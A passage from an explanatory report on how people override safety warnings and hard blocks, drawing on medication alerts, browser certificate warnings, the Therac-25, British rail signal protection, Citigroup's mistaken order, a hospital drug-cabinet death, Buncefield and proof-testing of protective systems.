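These rates do not measure how many of the overrides were mistakes. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) describes a hospital system whose alerts were mostly correct in content but often irrelevant to the patient. A doctor is right to override an irrelevant alert. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review of research up to April 2023, found that the appropriateness of overrides depended largely on the type of alert. It also found that researchers had mostly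 measured benefits and harms in separate studies, which makes the net benefit hard to estimate.

Clinicians may override some alerts because the patient has already taken a similar drug without trouble. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports on alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break some of these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4% when the patient had not. An earlier course without trouble is information that the check may lack, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because when a harm is rare, even most at-risk patients will have come through an earlier course unharmed.

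Results for milder alerts are mixed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts* covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. But *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* (2025) found clearly favourable results in only 12 of 28 studies of alerts meant to discourage unnecessary tests and treatments. Milder alerts, like hard stops, can also harm patients. In one study, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

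### Browser warnings and HSTS

Web browsers have provided far larger samples. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings shown to Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox users who had agreed to share data. Some warnings concerned sites that spread malicious software, and others phishing sites, which trick people into giving away information such as passwords. A third group, SSL warnings, appeared when the browser could not verify a site's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

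| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore obeyed five of the six warnings, which contradicts the common belief that users ignore them all. Warnings about malicious software and phishing are almost never false, because they come from a carefully maintained list of dangerous sites. Certificate warnings are often false, because a badly configured server can cause the same error as an attack. People dismissed certificate warnings much more often in both browsers, which is consistent with users having learned that these warnings are less reliable.

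Part of the gap between Firefox's and Chrome's click-through rates on certificate warnings comes from how often each browser showed the warning. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. Her click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior. Repeated alerts for the same patient can distort hospital override rates in the same way.

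The design of a warning also affects how often people dismiss it. In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned Chrome users to seven versions of the warning and recorded 130,754 appearances over ten days. A copy of Firefox's warning reduced the click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%, which is still more than half. Pictures of a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light made almost no difference. An extra step also made almost no difference, since 98% of the people who took the first step past the warning also took the second. In Firefox itself, about 15% of the people who reached the third step, a pop-up with technical details, went no further. A second button that asks whether the user is sure is therefore unlikely to stop many people at a launch gate.

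HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) lets a website instruct browsers to connect only over a verified, encrypted connection. If the site's certificate fails verification, the visitor gets an error page with no button for continuing. In 2013 Chrome came with a built-in list of HSTS sites and a list of the exact certificates to expect from certain other sites. The lists included Google, PayPal and Twitter. As a result, users could not bypass 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's.

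With HSTS, the site's owner chooses the block, which seems sensible because the owner knows whether the certificate should be valid, can repair it if it isn't, and loses visitors with every false block. The visitor usually knows nothing about the certificate and wants to read the page. Akhawe and Felt studied people's choices only on warnings they could bypass, so their data don't show whether blocked visitors gave up or found another way in.

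### Alert fatigue and rare hazards

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows seeing many alerts that did not matter. Someone who continues past a false alarm saves time and comes to no harm, so they learn that continuing is safe. A true alarm can have the same effect if the harm does not occur, as when a patient takes two drugs that can cause bleeding in combination but does not bleed.

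When a hazard is rare, almost all the alarms a person sees will be false, even if the check is good. Suppose a check catches 90% of real hazards and raises an alarm on 5% of safe launches, as in the earlier cost example, but only one launch in 1,000 is hazardous. Out of 100,000 launches, 100 are hazardous, and the check catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms on 4,995 of the 99,900 safe launches. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are true.

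In the cost rule's symbols, the share of alarms that are true is p·s / (p·s + (1−p)·f). This share falls quickly as the hazard becomes rarer.

| Chance that a launch is hazardous (p) | Share of alarms that are true | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 55.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 555.5 |

If 1.8% of alarms are true, there is about an even chance that a person's first 39 alarms will all be false. Catching more hazards barely helps, because even a check that caught every one would raise the share of true alarms only to 2.0%. To make half of the alarms true, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09%.

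Chrome users behaved as this account predicts. They dismissed warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common certificate error, more often than warnings about expired certificates (82% versus 57% of the time), and more quickly. However, they may have done so because they correctly judged that the common error was usually harmless, rather than out of fatigue.

A randomised trial in nine intensive care units, published in 2024, provides stronger evidence because the researchers changed the alerts. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a panel of Dutch specialists first judged that only 62% of the possible drug-interaction alerts were clinically relevant. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that when alerts were limited to combinations considered high-risk, staff gave those combinations 12% less often. Removing the less useful alerts apparently made the remaining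 ones more effective, although the gain was modest.

Alert fatigue does not always get worse with time. Clinicians overrode between 34% and 40% of the painkiller alerts each year from 2020 to 2024, with no clear trend. These alerts appeared only for patients with particular genes, so they may have been rare enough that clinicians kept reading them.

Some false alarms are faults that someone can fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital alert that fires when a doctor opens the medication review before the pharmacists have finished their part.

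The cost rule treats each check separately, but fatigue from a noisy warning can make people more likely to override true alarms from other checks on the same screen. The rule then underestimates the warning's harm, and deleting the warning may improve safety more than improving its wording would.

### From routine warnings to a rare launch decision

A committee that decides on a launch a few times a year works under very different conditions from a doctor or a web user. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds. A committee may have days, can order another test, and often has to put its reasons in writing, so it may well be better at telling true alarms from false ones. But stopping a launch can hurt a company far more than changing a prescription hurts a doctor, and members may be reluctant to contradict a chair who wants to go ahead.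 These studies did not measure either effect, so a designer should not use their override rates as estimates for a committee.

The arithmetic of rare hazards does carry over, because it does not depend on who reads the alarm. Alarms can also be common even when launches are rare. If a committee reviews 40 independent checks before each launch, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect two false alarms per launch on average. Only about 13% of launches would have none. Members can therefore get used to launching with alarms showing, even if they meet only three times a year.

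They also have less experience to correct them. Ten launches past a warning without harm don't prove that the warning is too cautious, though they may feel like proof. Even if the chance of harm were 26% per launch, ten launches in a row would be harmless about one time in 20.

A hard block on launches would probably cause the same kind of harm as the one in the warfarin trial, though not the same amount. The trial's block harmed patients whose needs did not fit the rule, and the researchers found them within six months because they checked every month for delayed treatment. A launch gate that operates three times a year could have a similar flaw for years before anyone saw a pattern. Its designers can get some evidence in advance by running the proposed check on the records of past launches and counting how many safe ones it would have stopped. This estimates the false-alarm rate, but if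 none of those launches went wrong, it can't show how many real hazards the check would catch.

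## How overridable warnings were redesigned after accidents

After a serious accident, designers often turn part of an overridable warning into a block, and investigators record in detail how people got past the warning. Four cases, from radiotherapy, railways, share trading and nursing, show which errors designers blocked and which they left to the operator.

### The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine

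The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, a turntable moved a metal target into the beam's path, and the machine fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than usual at it. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, one person developed that software over several years, reusing parts of a program begun in 1972 for an even older model.

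When the software detected a fault, it either suspended the treatment, which required the operator to reset the machine, or paused it. The pause was an overridable warning, because the operator could continue by pressing one key, P for "proceed", up to five times before a reset was required. The message shown with a pause was often just the word "malfunction" and a number.

Operators pressed P because the messages were cryptic, frequent and usually harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had stopped paying much attention to malfunctions, and that she had come away from training believing an overdose was practically impossible.

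In March 1986, an operator of a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The screen showed the correction, but the software did not apply it to every part of the machine's set-up. The machine fired, paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a dose reading far below the prescribed dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines massively overdosed six people, several of whom died.

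A better message could at most have prevented the second dose in Tyler, because the first had already hit the patient when the message appeared. Preventing the first required checking the turntable before the beam came on.

As its first remedy, AECL told hospitals to pull the cap off the key that operators used to go back and edit a prescription, and to tape over the contacts underneath. The FDA considered this inadequate. In January 1987, a different software error caused another overdose. The FDA then wrote to AECL that "hardware interlocking of the turntable" appeared necessary in addition to the changes the company had already proposed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* reproduces the letter.

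The final corrective plan contained more than 20 changes. Any dose-related fault would suspend the treatment, and the operator would have to re-enter all the settings before restarting. New interlocks would keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the right position for the chosen treatment. A separate hardware circuit would cut the beam after a single bad pulse, independently of the software. AECL also replaced the numbered messages with meaningful ones. The plan removed the option to resume with one key only for dose-related faults, so operators could presumably still use it after other faults.

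All six known overdoses happened before AECL completed these changes, but only 11 of the machines were in use, so a few years without another would be weak evidence that the changes worked. The Therac-20 provides better evidence. Its software contained the same error that caused the Tyler accidents, and users at one university noticed it only because the machine kept blowing fuses when its protective circuits shut it down. The comparison is close to a natural experiment on the value of an independent interlock, although the two machines differed in other ways. The record is also incomplete because, as Leveson points out in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents.

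Fixing only the two software errors would have left the Therac-25 exposed to the next error. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson warns that where engineers still install hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup may fail along with the system it is meant to protect.

### Red signals on British railways

On British trains, the Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn in the cab when the train approaches a signal that is not green, and the driver must press a button. If the driver does not respond in time, the emergency brake comes on, as The Straits Times' *Driver killed in UK train collision passed red signal, say investigators* explains. If the driver presses the button, the train carries on, even towards a red signal. AWS therefore protects against a driver who has fallen asleep, but it is only an overridable warning for one who is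 awake and mistaken.

The same horn sounds for a yellow signal, which means "prepare to stop", and for a red one. On a busy line, a driver following another train may pass several yellow signals in a row, pressing a button to cancel the warning each time without needing to brake hard. The driver can get into the habit of pressing the button without reading the signal.

In March 1989, a driver passed a red signal at Purley, south of London, and ran into the train ahead, killing five people. He was convicted of manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction in 2007 after hearing that drivers had passed the same signal at red four times in the five years before the crash. At Ladbroke Grove in October 1999, another driver cancelled the warnings, passed a red signal and hit a high-speed train head-on. Thirty-one people died, according to RailStaff's *Risk from trains passing red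 signals has been cut by 90%* (2017).

The crash at Southall in September 1997, which killed seven people, resulted instead from a bypass. The high-speed train's Automatic Warning System (AWS) was out of action, so the driver, who was putting things away in his bag, heard no horn. The train also carried Automatic Train Protection (ATP), a much stronger system that monitors speed continuously and brakes automatically, but nobody had switched it on. A better warning would not have helped if staff could still run the train without it.

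Fitting ATP across the whole network would have been very expensive. Railway engineers had been working on a cheaper substitute since 1994, and the government made it compulsory after Ladbroke Grove. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes automatically. Radio loops between the rails at a red signal stop any train that passes over them, and another set before the signal acts as a speed trap, stopping any train approaching too fast. Where line speeds exceed 100 mph, the trap is typically set at 46 mph, which is enough to stop a train at up to 75 mph if there are 200 metres of clear track beyond the signal. These figures come from *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft by the Train Protection Strategy Group, an industry working group. When the programme finished in 2003, about 13,000 signals, or 42% of the total, had TPWS,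 mostly where a mistake could lead to a collision at a junction.

The driver can't cancel a TPWS stop while the train is moving, but can reset the equipment and drive on once it has stopped. The rules make this an escalated override by requiring the driver to call the signaller first, but the equipment doesn't enforce the call. By the end of 2014, TPWS had stopped trains 929 times after they passed red signals without permission, and in 41 of those cases, about one in 23, the driver reset it and continued. One likely reason is that drivers misread why the brakes had come on. New trains therefore have three indicator lights instead of the old display, and drivers get extra training. The industry concluded that changing the display on existing trains would cost more than it was worth, and left the decision to each company.

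The group considered making the speed trap stricter for trains with weak brakes but decided against it, partly because more frequent stops could make drivers lose faith in the system and reset it more readily. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, raised the same objection to fitting TPWS at temporary speed limits. These objections suggest that alert fatigue can also weaken an automatic brake if the driver can release it alone.

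Crews can also disable TPWS before it acts. In 2015 the crew of a steam train near Wootton Bassett isolated AWS to get round an unwanted brake application, which also disabled TPWS, and the train later passed a red signal. A minister had told Parliament in 2003 that no driver had passed a red signal by cancelling TPWS, because drivers could not switch it off (Hansard, 2003). TPWS can also isolate itself, as it did on a train being prepared for departure at Greenford in 2014. The only indication was a flashing light in the cab, and the train went on to pass two red signals, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB, 2014). A fail-closed design would have prevented that train from departing.

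An index of risk, which takes into account how close each train came to a collision and how bad the collision would have been, is a better measure of whether TPWS worked than the number of red signals trains pass. As the regulator, ORR, explains in *Signals passed at danger*, train protection doesn't prevent a train from passing a red signal, but reduces the consequences. Trains passed 238 red signals in the year to September 2012, the lowest count up to then, and 291 in 2014. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, recorded 306 in 2024/25.

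By that measure the improvement was large. The most serious cases fell by 70% in the 18 months to March 2003, and RSSB put the total reduction in risk at more than 90% over the 20 years after Southall. TPWS was only one cause. The strategy group names two others, an industry-wide campaign on red signals and the withdrawal of old carriages that crumpled easily in a crash. The group's figure of a 396% fall between 2003 and 2008 is impossible, since nothing can fall by more than 100%. The equipment has been reliable. Between 2002 and April 2013, it should have applied the brakes 1,770 times after a train passed a red signal, and it failed to operate properly on five of those occasions. In two of the five, staff had already isolated it because of a fault.

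Progress then stopped, with the index at 53% of its 2006 level in December 2009, 61% in December 2014 and 52% in 2024/25. Even a perfectly reliable TPWS has limits. RAIB (2008) found that it worked correctly at Didcot in 2007, but the train still stopped on the line it was supposed to stay clear of. Braking also depends on grip between wheel and rail, and RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026) describes how poor adhesion contributed to a fatal collision in Wales in 2024. Full ATP was meant to replace TPWS within ten years (ORR, 2025), but in 2015 the strategy group was planning to keep TPWS for another 25 to 35 years.

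On 19 June 2026, a train passed a red signal near Bedford and hit a stationary train, killing the moving train's driver and injuring more than 160 people. RailStaff had reported in 2017 that no one had died in a collision caused by a train passing a red signal since Ladbroke Grove. A fault in the first train's AWS equipment had applied its brakes and left it standing on the main line. Gordons' *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026) reports that the second train passed two yellow signals before the red one and hit the first train at about 49 mph. White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* (2026) reports that the second train passed the red signal at 58 mph and then accelerated, and that its brakes came on only ten seconds before the impact. According to Hutchinson's *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults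 and missed warnings* (2026), the investigators' interim report describes missed warnings and unrecognised alarms.

It is unclear from press accounts whether TPWS covered that signal. The law required it mainly at signals protecting junctions, and the industry had no plans to fit it generally on plain line. Whatever the investigators conclude, the accident began with a false block. A stationary train is safe only if the driver of the train behind stops, so even a fail-closed brake can create a hazard.

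### Citigroup's US$444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth US$58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, investigated the incident. Their decisions are FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA's definitions of hard and soft blocks appear earlier.

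The bank's order system raised 711 alerts and put them all in a single pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. The PRA counted 65 of the alerts as hard blocks and the rest as soft warnings. Without scrolling down, the trader could click one button to cancel everything or another to override the soft warnings.

The trader chose to override, and the design made that easy. An outside source of price data was unavailable that morning, so the system used a price of minus one, and the field that normally displayed the value of the basket showed minus 58 million. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them. A soft block for any basket above $100 million should also have displayed the total. It looked like an independent check but relied on the same missing data, so it displayed only a message that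 the value could not be found, at the bottom of the list.

Traders had also learned to expect the pop-up. In November 2020, another trader on the same desk had closed one without acting on it and later explained that the pop-up appeared often because of data problems. That mistake cost very little. Three months earlier, the bank's auditors had found that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate.

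After the override, a final confirmation box correctly showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This is consistent with the browser experiment in which almost everyone who took the first step past a warning also took the second.

The FCA traces what happened to the orders.

| Stage | Orders | Value (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | 444 billion |
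| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | 248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | 7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | 189 billion |
| Suspended once trading had begun | 242 | 163 billion |
| Still available when the trader cancelled | 42 | 24.6 billion |

The FCA gives two totals for what the bank blocked, $248 billion and $255 billion. The larger includes $7 billion that the second system rejected for missing data and closed markets. The PRA gives no total for the blocked orders, but its figure for the orders that reached the second system, $196 billion, matches the FCA's. The PRA counts 65 hard-block alerts and the FCA counts 58 blocked orders, probably because an order that was too large in both value and number of shares raised two alerts. The seven orders rejected later would also account for the difference, but the PRA places all 65 alerts in the first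 system's pop-up.

The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The loss could have been far greater, but the trading system was releasing each order in small slices over the day, so less than 1% of the accepted value had been sold when the trader noticed the error. The system had sent 284 advisories about large orders to a desk that was covering for absent colleagues, but nobody there escalated them. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team did not send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had found the error without their help and cancelled the orders.

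Within two weeks the bank had cut its hard limit on a single share order from $2 billion to $250 million. It had also added hard blocks on any basket above $4 billion, which its New York desk had blocked since 2013, and on any order larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume. In the same two weeks it tightened a control that suspended trading in a share when the price moved too far. Staff had loosened that control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

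Any of the three hard blocks would have reduced the damage, and according to the FCA either of the two new ones would have cancelled every order in the basket. But a smaller error would still get through. If the trader had meant to sell $58 million and added one zero, the basket would have been worth $580 million, well under the new hard limit. Spread over 349 shares, it would probably have stayed under the single-order limits too. For a sale meant to be $58 million, only soft blocks guard against an error of up to about 69 times the intended size. That may be sensible, since a real client order can be worth $580 million, but it means the quality of the soft warning still matters. Both regulators said the pop-up was poorly designed, and the FCA's list of immediate changes does not include a new pop-up.

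Nobody has published figures showing whether these changes reduced errors. The PRA required the bank to appoint an outside reviewer, who concluded that the bank had taken positive steps to prevent a repeat. The reviewer also found that the bank tested each system separately and never followed a trade through all of them. Together, the regulators fined the bank about £61.6 million.

The PRA's notice describes two other incidents that raise concerns about relying on hard limits. In the roughly 13 months to February 2021, traders using a different system changed its maximum trade size about 985 times without the required approval, apparently unaware that they needed it. In January 2021, when engineers switched off a redundant check, a software bug also switched off the control against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed for four months because the disabled control raised no alarms. In May, that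 system sent more than a million orders to an exchange at about 600 per second, and the exchange, not the bank, spotted the problem.

### The drug cabinet at Vanderbilt

Hospital wards keep many of their drugs in computer-controlled cabinets. Normally a nurse chooses from a list of drugs that a pharmacist has approved for that patient. In an emergency, the nurse can press "override" and take a drug before the pharmacist has checked the order. The override also expands the list to every drug that the hospital allows staff to take this way.

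In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center ordered the sedative Versed for a 75-year-old woman who was anxious about a scan. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into the medication cabinet and found nothing, because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She switched to override, typed "VE" again, and took the drug that came up, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

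Vaught missed a warning on the screen and another on the cap of the vial. She later told the state nursing board that she had been distracted, and that nurses overrode the cabinets every day, even to get a bag of fluids. The hospital had recently introduced a new records system, which delayed withdrawals made without an override. At her trial, a hospital witness testified that the hospital had solved the cabinet problems weeks before the accident. If Vaught's account is right, nurses no longer reserved the override for emergencies, and its warning carried almost no information.

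The patient stopped breathing and died the next day. In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a non-profit, recommended that cabinets require at least five letters of a drug's name in a search. It also urged hospitals to shorten the lists of drugs that staff can take by override, and to keep paralysing drugs out of wards that don't need them, or in sealed emergency kits. Omnicell, one of the two main American cabinet makers, added the five-letter search in a 2020 update, but each hospital had to switch it on. The other, BD, announced plans to make it standard.

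The override remains, because a nurse treating a patient whose heart has stopped can't wait for a pharmacist. Removing a drug from the override list turns its soft block into an escalated one, so hospitals can choose drug by drug, much as the army's generators sort their faults. The five-letter rule makes the wrong drug less likely to appear on the screen but doesn't block it.

The rule would have prevented this mistake, since no name beginning with "VERSE" leads to vecuronium. It helps less with names such as hydrocodone, hydromorphone and hydrocortisone (two opioids and a steroid), which share their first five letters. The longer search also delays a nurse who is in a hurry and can't spell the name. It is hard to tell whether the changes have saved lives, because fatal mix-ups with paralysing drugs are so rare that a hospital could go for many years without one under either design.

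### What the redesigns share and where they differ

The Tyler operator, the London trader and the Nashville nurse each held a false belief that the screen did little to correct. The operator saw a dose that looked too low, the trader saw the expected 58 million, and the nurse saw a drug name beginning with the right letters. When asked to confirm, such a person answers from the same false belief. The most convincing changes check something that doesn't depend on that belief, such as the position of a turntable, the speed of a train at a fixed point or the total value of a basket.

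The designers also blocked much less than they could have. AECL removed the one-key restart for dose faults, and Citigroup set its basket limit at nearly 70 times the size of the order the trader had intended. Such narrow blocks rarely stop legitimate work, which probably helped them stay in place. But because they are so narrow, many ordinary mistakes still trigger only the old warning.

The ways to get past these blocks vary more. A Therac-25 operator had to re-enter the whole prescription, which took time but needed nobody's permission. A Citigroup trader has to make the basket smaller. A train driver is supposed to ask the signaller but can move without asking, and 41 drivers did. Their moves are the clearest evidence in these cases that a rule requiring permission is weaker than equipment that enforces it.

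The turntable interlock and the basket limit also act earlier than TPWS, before anything dangerous has started. TPWS has to stop a train of several hundred tonnes that is already moving, so its success depends on distance, brakes and dry rails. If it had been a check on departure, it would have prevented what happened at Didcot.

Only the railway has enough data to estimate how well its redesign works, because it records every red signal passed, including the hundreds each year that lead to no harm. The other three cases are single accidents or short series of them, and we know about them because a warning failed. When a warning works, such as when a trader reads the pop-up and cancels the order, nobody writes a report. A fatal accident can happen whether people heed a warning 999 times in 1,000 or only half the time, and the investigation would read much the same in either case. Accident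 reports are therefore useful for learning how people get past a warning, but trials and complete logs give better estimates of how often they do.

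## Building a block that works and stays in use

A hard block prevents harm only while it works and people leave it switched on. Engineers know a good deal about keeping a block working. Getting people to leave it on is harder, because a block that interrupts their work gives them a reason to disable it.

### The overfilled tank at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. A gauge showed the level in the control room and was supposed to set off three alarms as the tank filled. If the petrol rose above the highest alarm level, a separate switch was supposed to close the valves and stop the delivery. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., the switch did not react, and by 5:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. The vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire burned for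 five days. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a joint report by two British regulators, describes causes that match most of the requirements for a working block.

A block has to cover every route a launch can take. The Buncefield switch met this requirement because it acted on the valves of every pipeline bringing in fuel. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard limit that would have stopped the mistaken order, but the limit didn't cover London, where the order came from.

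The block also has to be independent of what it guards, or one fault can disable both. All three alarms at Buncefield took their reading from the same gauge. When it stuck below the lowest alarm level, none of them could sound. Leveson warns that independence is hard to achieve, because a monitor usually needs access to the information it is checking, and its designers may share a wrong assumption with the designers of the machine. Extra protective devices also add complexity, which introduces new errors.

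The separate switch had its own sensor but was not fail-closed. A padlock had to hold its test lever in the working position. Without the padlock, the lever could drop and disable the switch, and the tank could still fill. In a fail-closed design, a loose lever would have shut the valves. Leveson gives the example of air brakes. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. She also advises against treating the absence of an "armed" signal as proof that a system is unarmed, because a broken wire would also stop the signal.

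A block should show which condition stopped the launch. Otherwise staff have to guess, and the easiest guess is that the block is wrong, as it was for the Therac-25 operators who saw only a number. The message should also distinguish an unmet condition from a broken check, since different people fix them. Someone then has to act on the message. The Buncefield gauge had been sticking intermittently since August, and according to an article published by IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, staff had given up logging the regular faults.

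A block needs regular testing because it does nothing on a normal day, so nobody notices when it breaks. But a test can leave the block disabled. The company that installed and maintained the Buncefield switch did not fit the padlock that held the switch's test lever in the working position, because it thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering. After the periodic tests, the lever was therefore either in the disabled position or free to fall into it. IChemE adds that tanks had run for months without working switches, and that operating staff doubted the switch even though it passed its tests.

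A written reminder to restore the block after a test is a weak remedy, since it depends on a tired technician following it at the end of a job. The equipment should make the step unavoidable. At Buncefield, for example, the valves could have been designed to stay shut until someone locked the lever in its working position.

### How often to test a block

Suppose hidden dangerous faults arise at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every T hours finds all of them, so staff can repair them at once. The chance that the block has failed by t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is below about 0.1. The chance therefore rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. Its average is about λT/2, because a fault arises on average halfway between two tests and then goes unnoticed for T/2 hours.

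*Proof Testing* (Green and Bell, 2017) gives the example of a protective system with a λ of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one dangerous fault in 71 years. If staff test it once a year, T is 8,760 hours and λT/2 is 0.007, so the system is out of action 0.7% of the time, or about 61 hours a year. If a hazard arises at a random moment, the system has a 0.7% chance of failing to stop it.

Two international standards use this probability to grade protective systems into safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers those in the process industries, such as oil and chemicals. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats both as good practice in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*. For a system that is rarely needed, SIL 1 means an average chance of failure between 1% and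 10%. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4, at between 0.001% and 0.01%.

The table shows how the test interval alone changes the grade in this example. The seven-week row is an addition to Green and Bell's figures, calculated with the same formula.

| Time between tests | Share of time out of action | Highest level the system can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.09% | SIL 3 |
| 1 year | 0.7% | SIL 2 |
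| 2 years | 1.4% | SIL 1 |
| 10 years | 7.0% | SIL 1 |

Real tests miss some faults. HSE points out that some components can't be tested without destroying them, such as canisters of powder for suppressing explosions, and that testing others would expose workers to danger. Let c be the share of faults that the regular test finds, and let T₂ be the time between complete overhauls, which find the rest. The share of time out of action is then

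c·λT/2 + (1−c)·λT₂/2

If the yearly test finds 90% of faults and the overhaul comes every ten years, the system in the example is out of action 1.3% of the time, which drops it from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The 10% of faults that the test misses cause more than half of that downtime. Halving the share of missed faults or testing twice as often would each cut the total to about 1.0%, still just short of SIL 2.

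The formula assumes that the hazard can arise at any moment, as it can with a fuel tank. A launch usually has a planned time, so the crew can test the block shortly beforehand. The relevant risk is then that of a fault since that test, not the average over the whole interval. With the same λ, the chance of a new fault within 24 hours of a test is about 0.004%. For a gate that operates three times a year, testing before each launch is better than testing on a fixed date, provided that the test leaves the block working.

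If hazards arise more often than tests are run, testing hardly helps, because a hazard will usually expose the fault before a test does. In such cases the standards normally grade a system by its dangerous failures per hour.

### How often people disable machine guards

These calculations cover random hardware faults but not people switching the block off on purpose, which is probably the strongest practical objection to hard blocks.

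The best-known figures come from a study of German industry. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, surveyed 940 people for the country's accident insurers. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were attending training courses. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37% of the protective devices on machines were disabled permanently or some of the time. Safety specialists employed by the companies estimated just under a third. The researchers had considered inspecting every company instead of relying on estimates, but the metal industry alone had about 133,000.

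They also examined 202 cases in detail, mostly in small and medium-sized metalworking companies. Most of the machines were not very old, with 58% dating from 1995 or later. Inspectors chose cases they had noticed or staff had pointed out, so obvious cases are probably overrepresented.

People disabled the guards mainly to work faster. Researchers asked the 940 respondents for reasons, and 43% of the answers concerned saving time, pressure to perform or higher output. In the detailed cases, operators also said they needed to see what the machine was doing. On roughly 30% to 40% of the machines whose guards were disabled for automatic running or for setting up, the work could not be done safely with the guard active, so training would not have solved the problem.

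In 69% of the cases where someone had disabled a guard for a particular kind of work, nobody restored it for automatic running, even though doing so was usually quick. Operators rated the risk at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that operators learn from many uneventful days to expect that nothing will happen, much as people learn to dismiss a warning. But 27 accidents and 13 near misses had happened on the 202 machines, though not all of them because of a disabled guard.

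From 2020 to 2022, DGUV, the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, ran a newer survey of 839 people, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. Respondents estimated that guards were disabled on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. More than half believed the practice had declined over the previous ten years.

The two surveys don't show whether they were right. The later one covered more industries and asked about machines, while the earlier one asked about protective devices, of which a machine may have several. (DGUV's English summary of the earlier report mistakenly applies the 37% to machines.) In wood and metalworking, the closest match to the earlier study, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines, so there is little sign of improvement there.

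Respondents to the later survey most often named troubleshooting (63%), setting up (52%) and repair (51%) as the tasks for which people disabled guards. About 45% said that people disabled movable guards, such as interlocked doors, frequently or permanently, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers. DGUV says this is because light barriers hinder the work less. They may also be harder to defeat.

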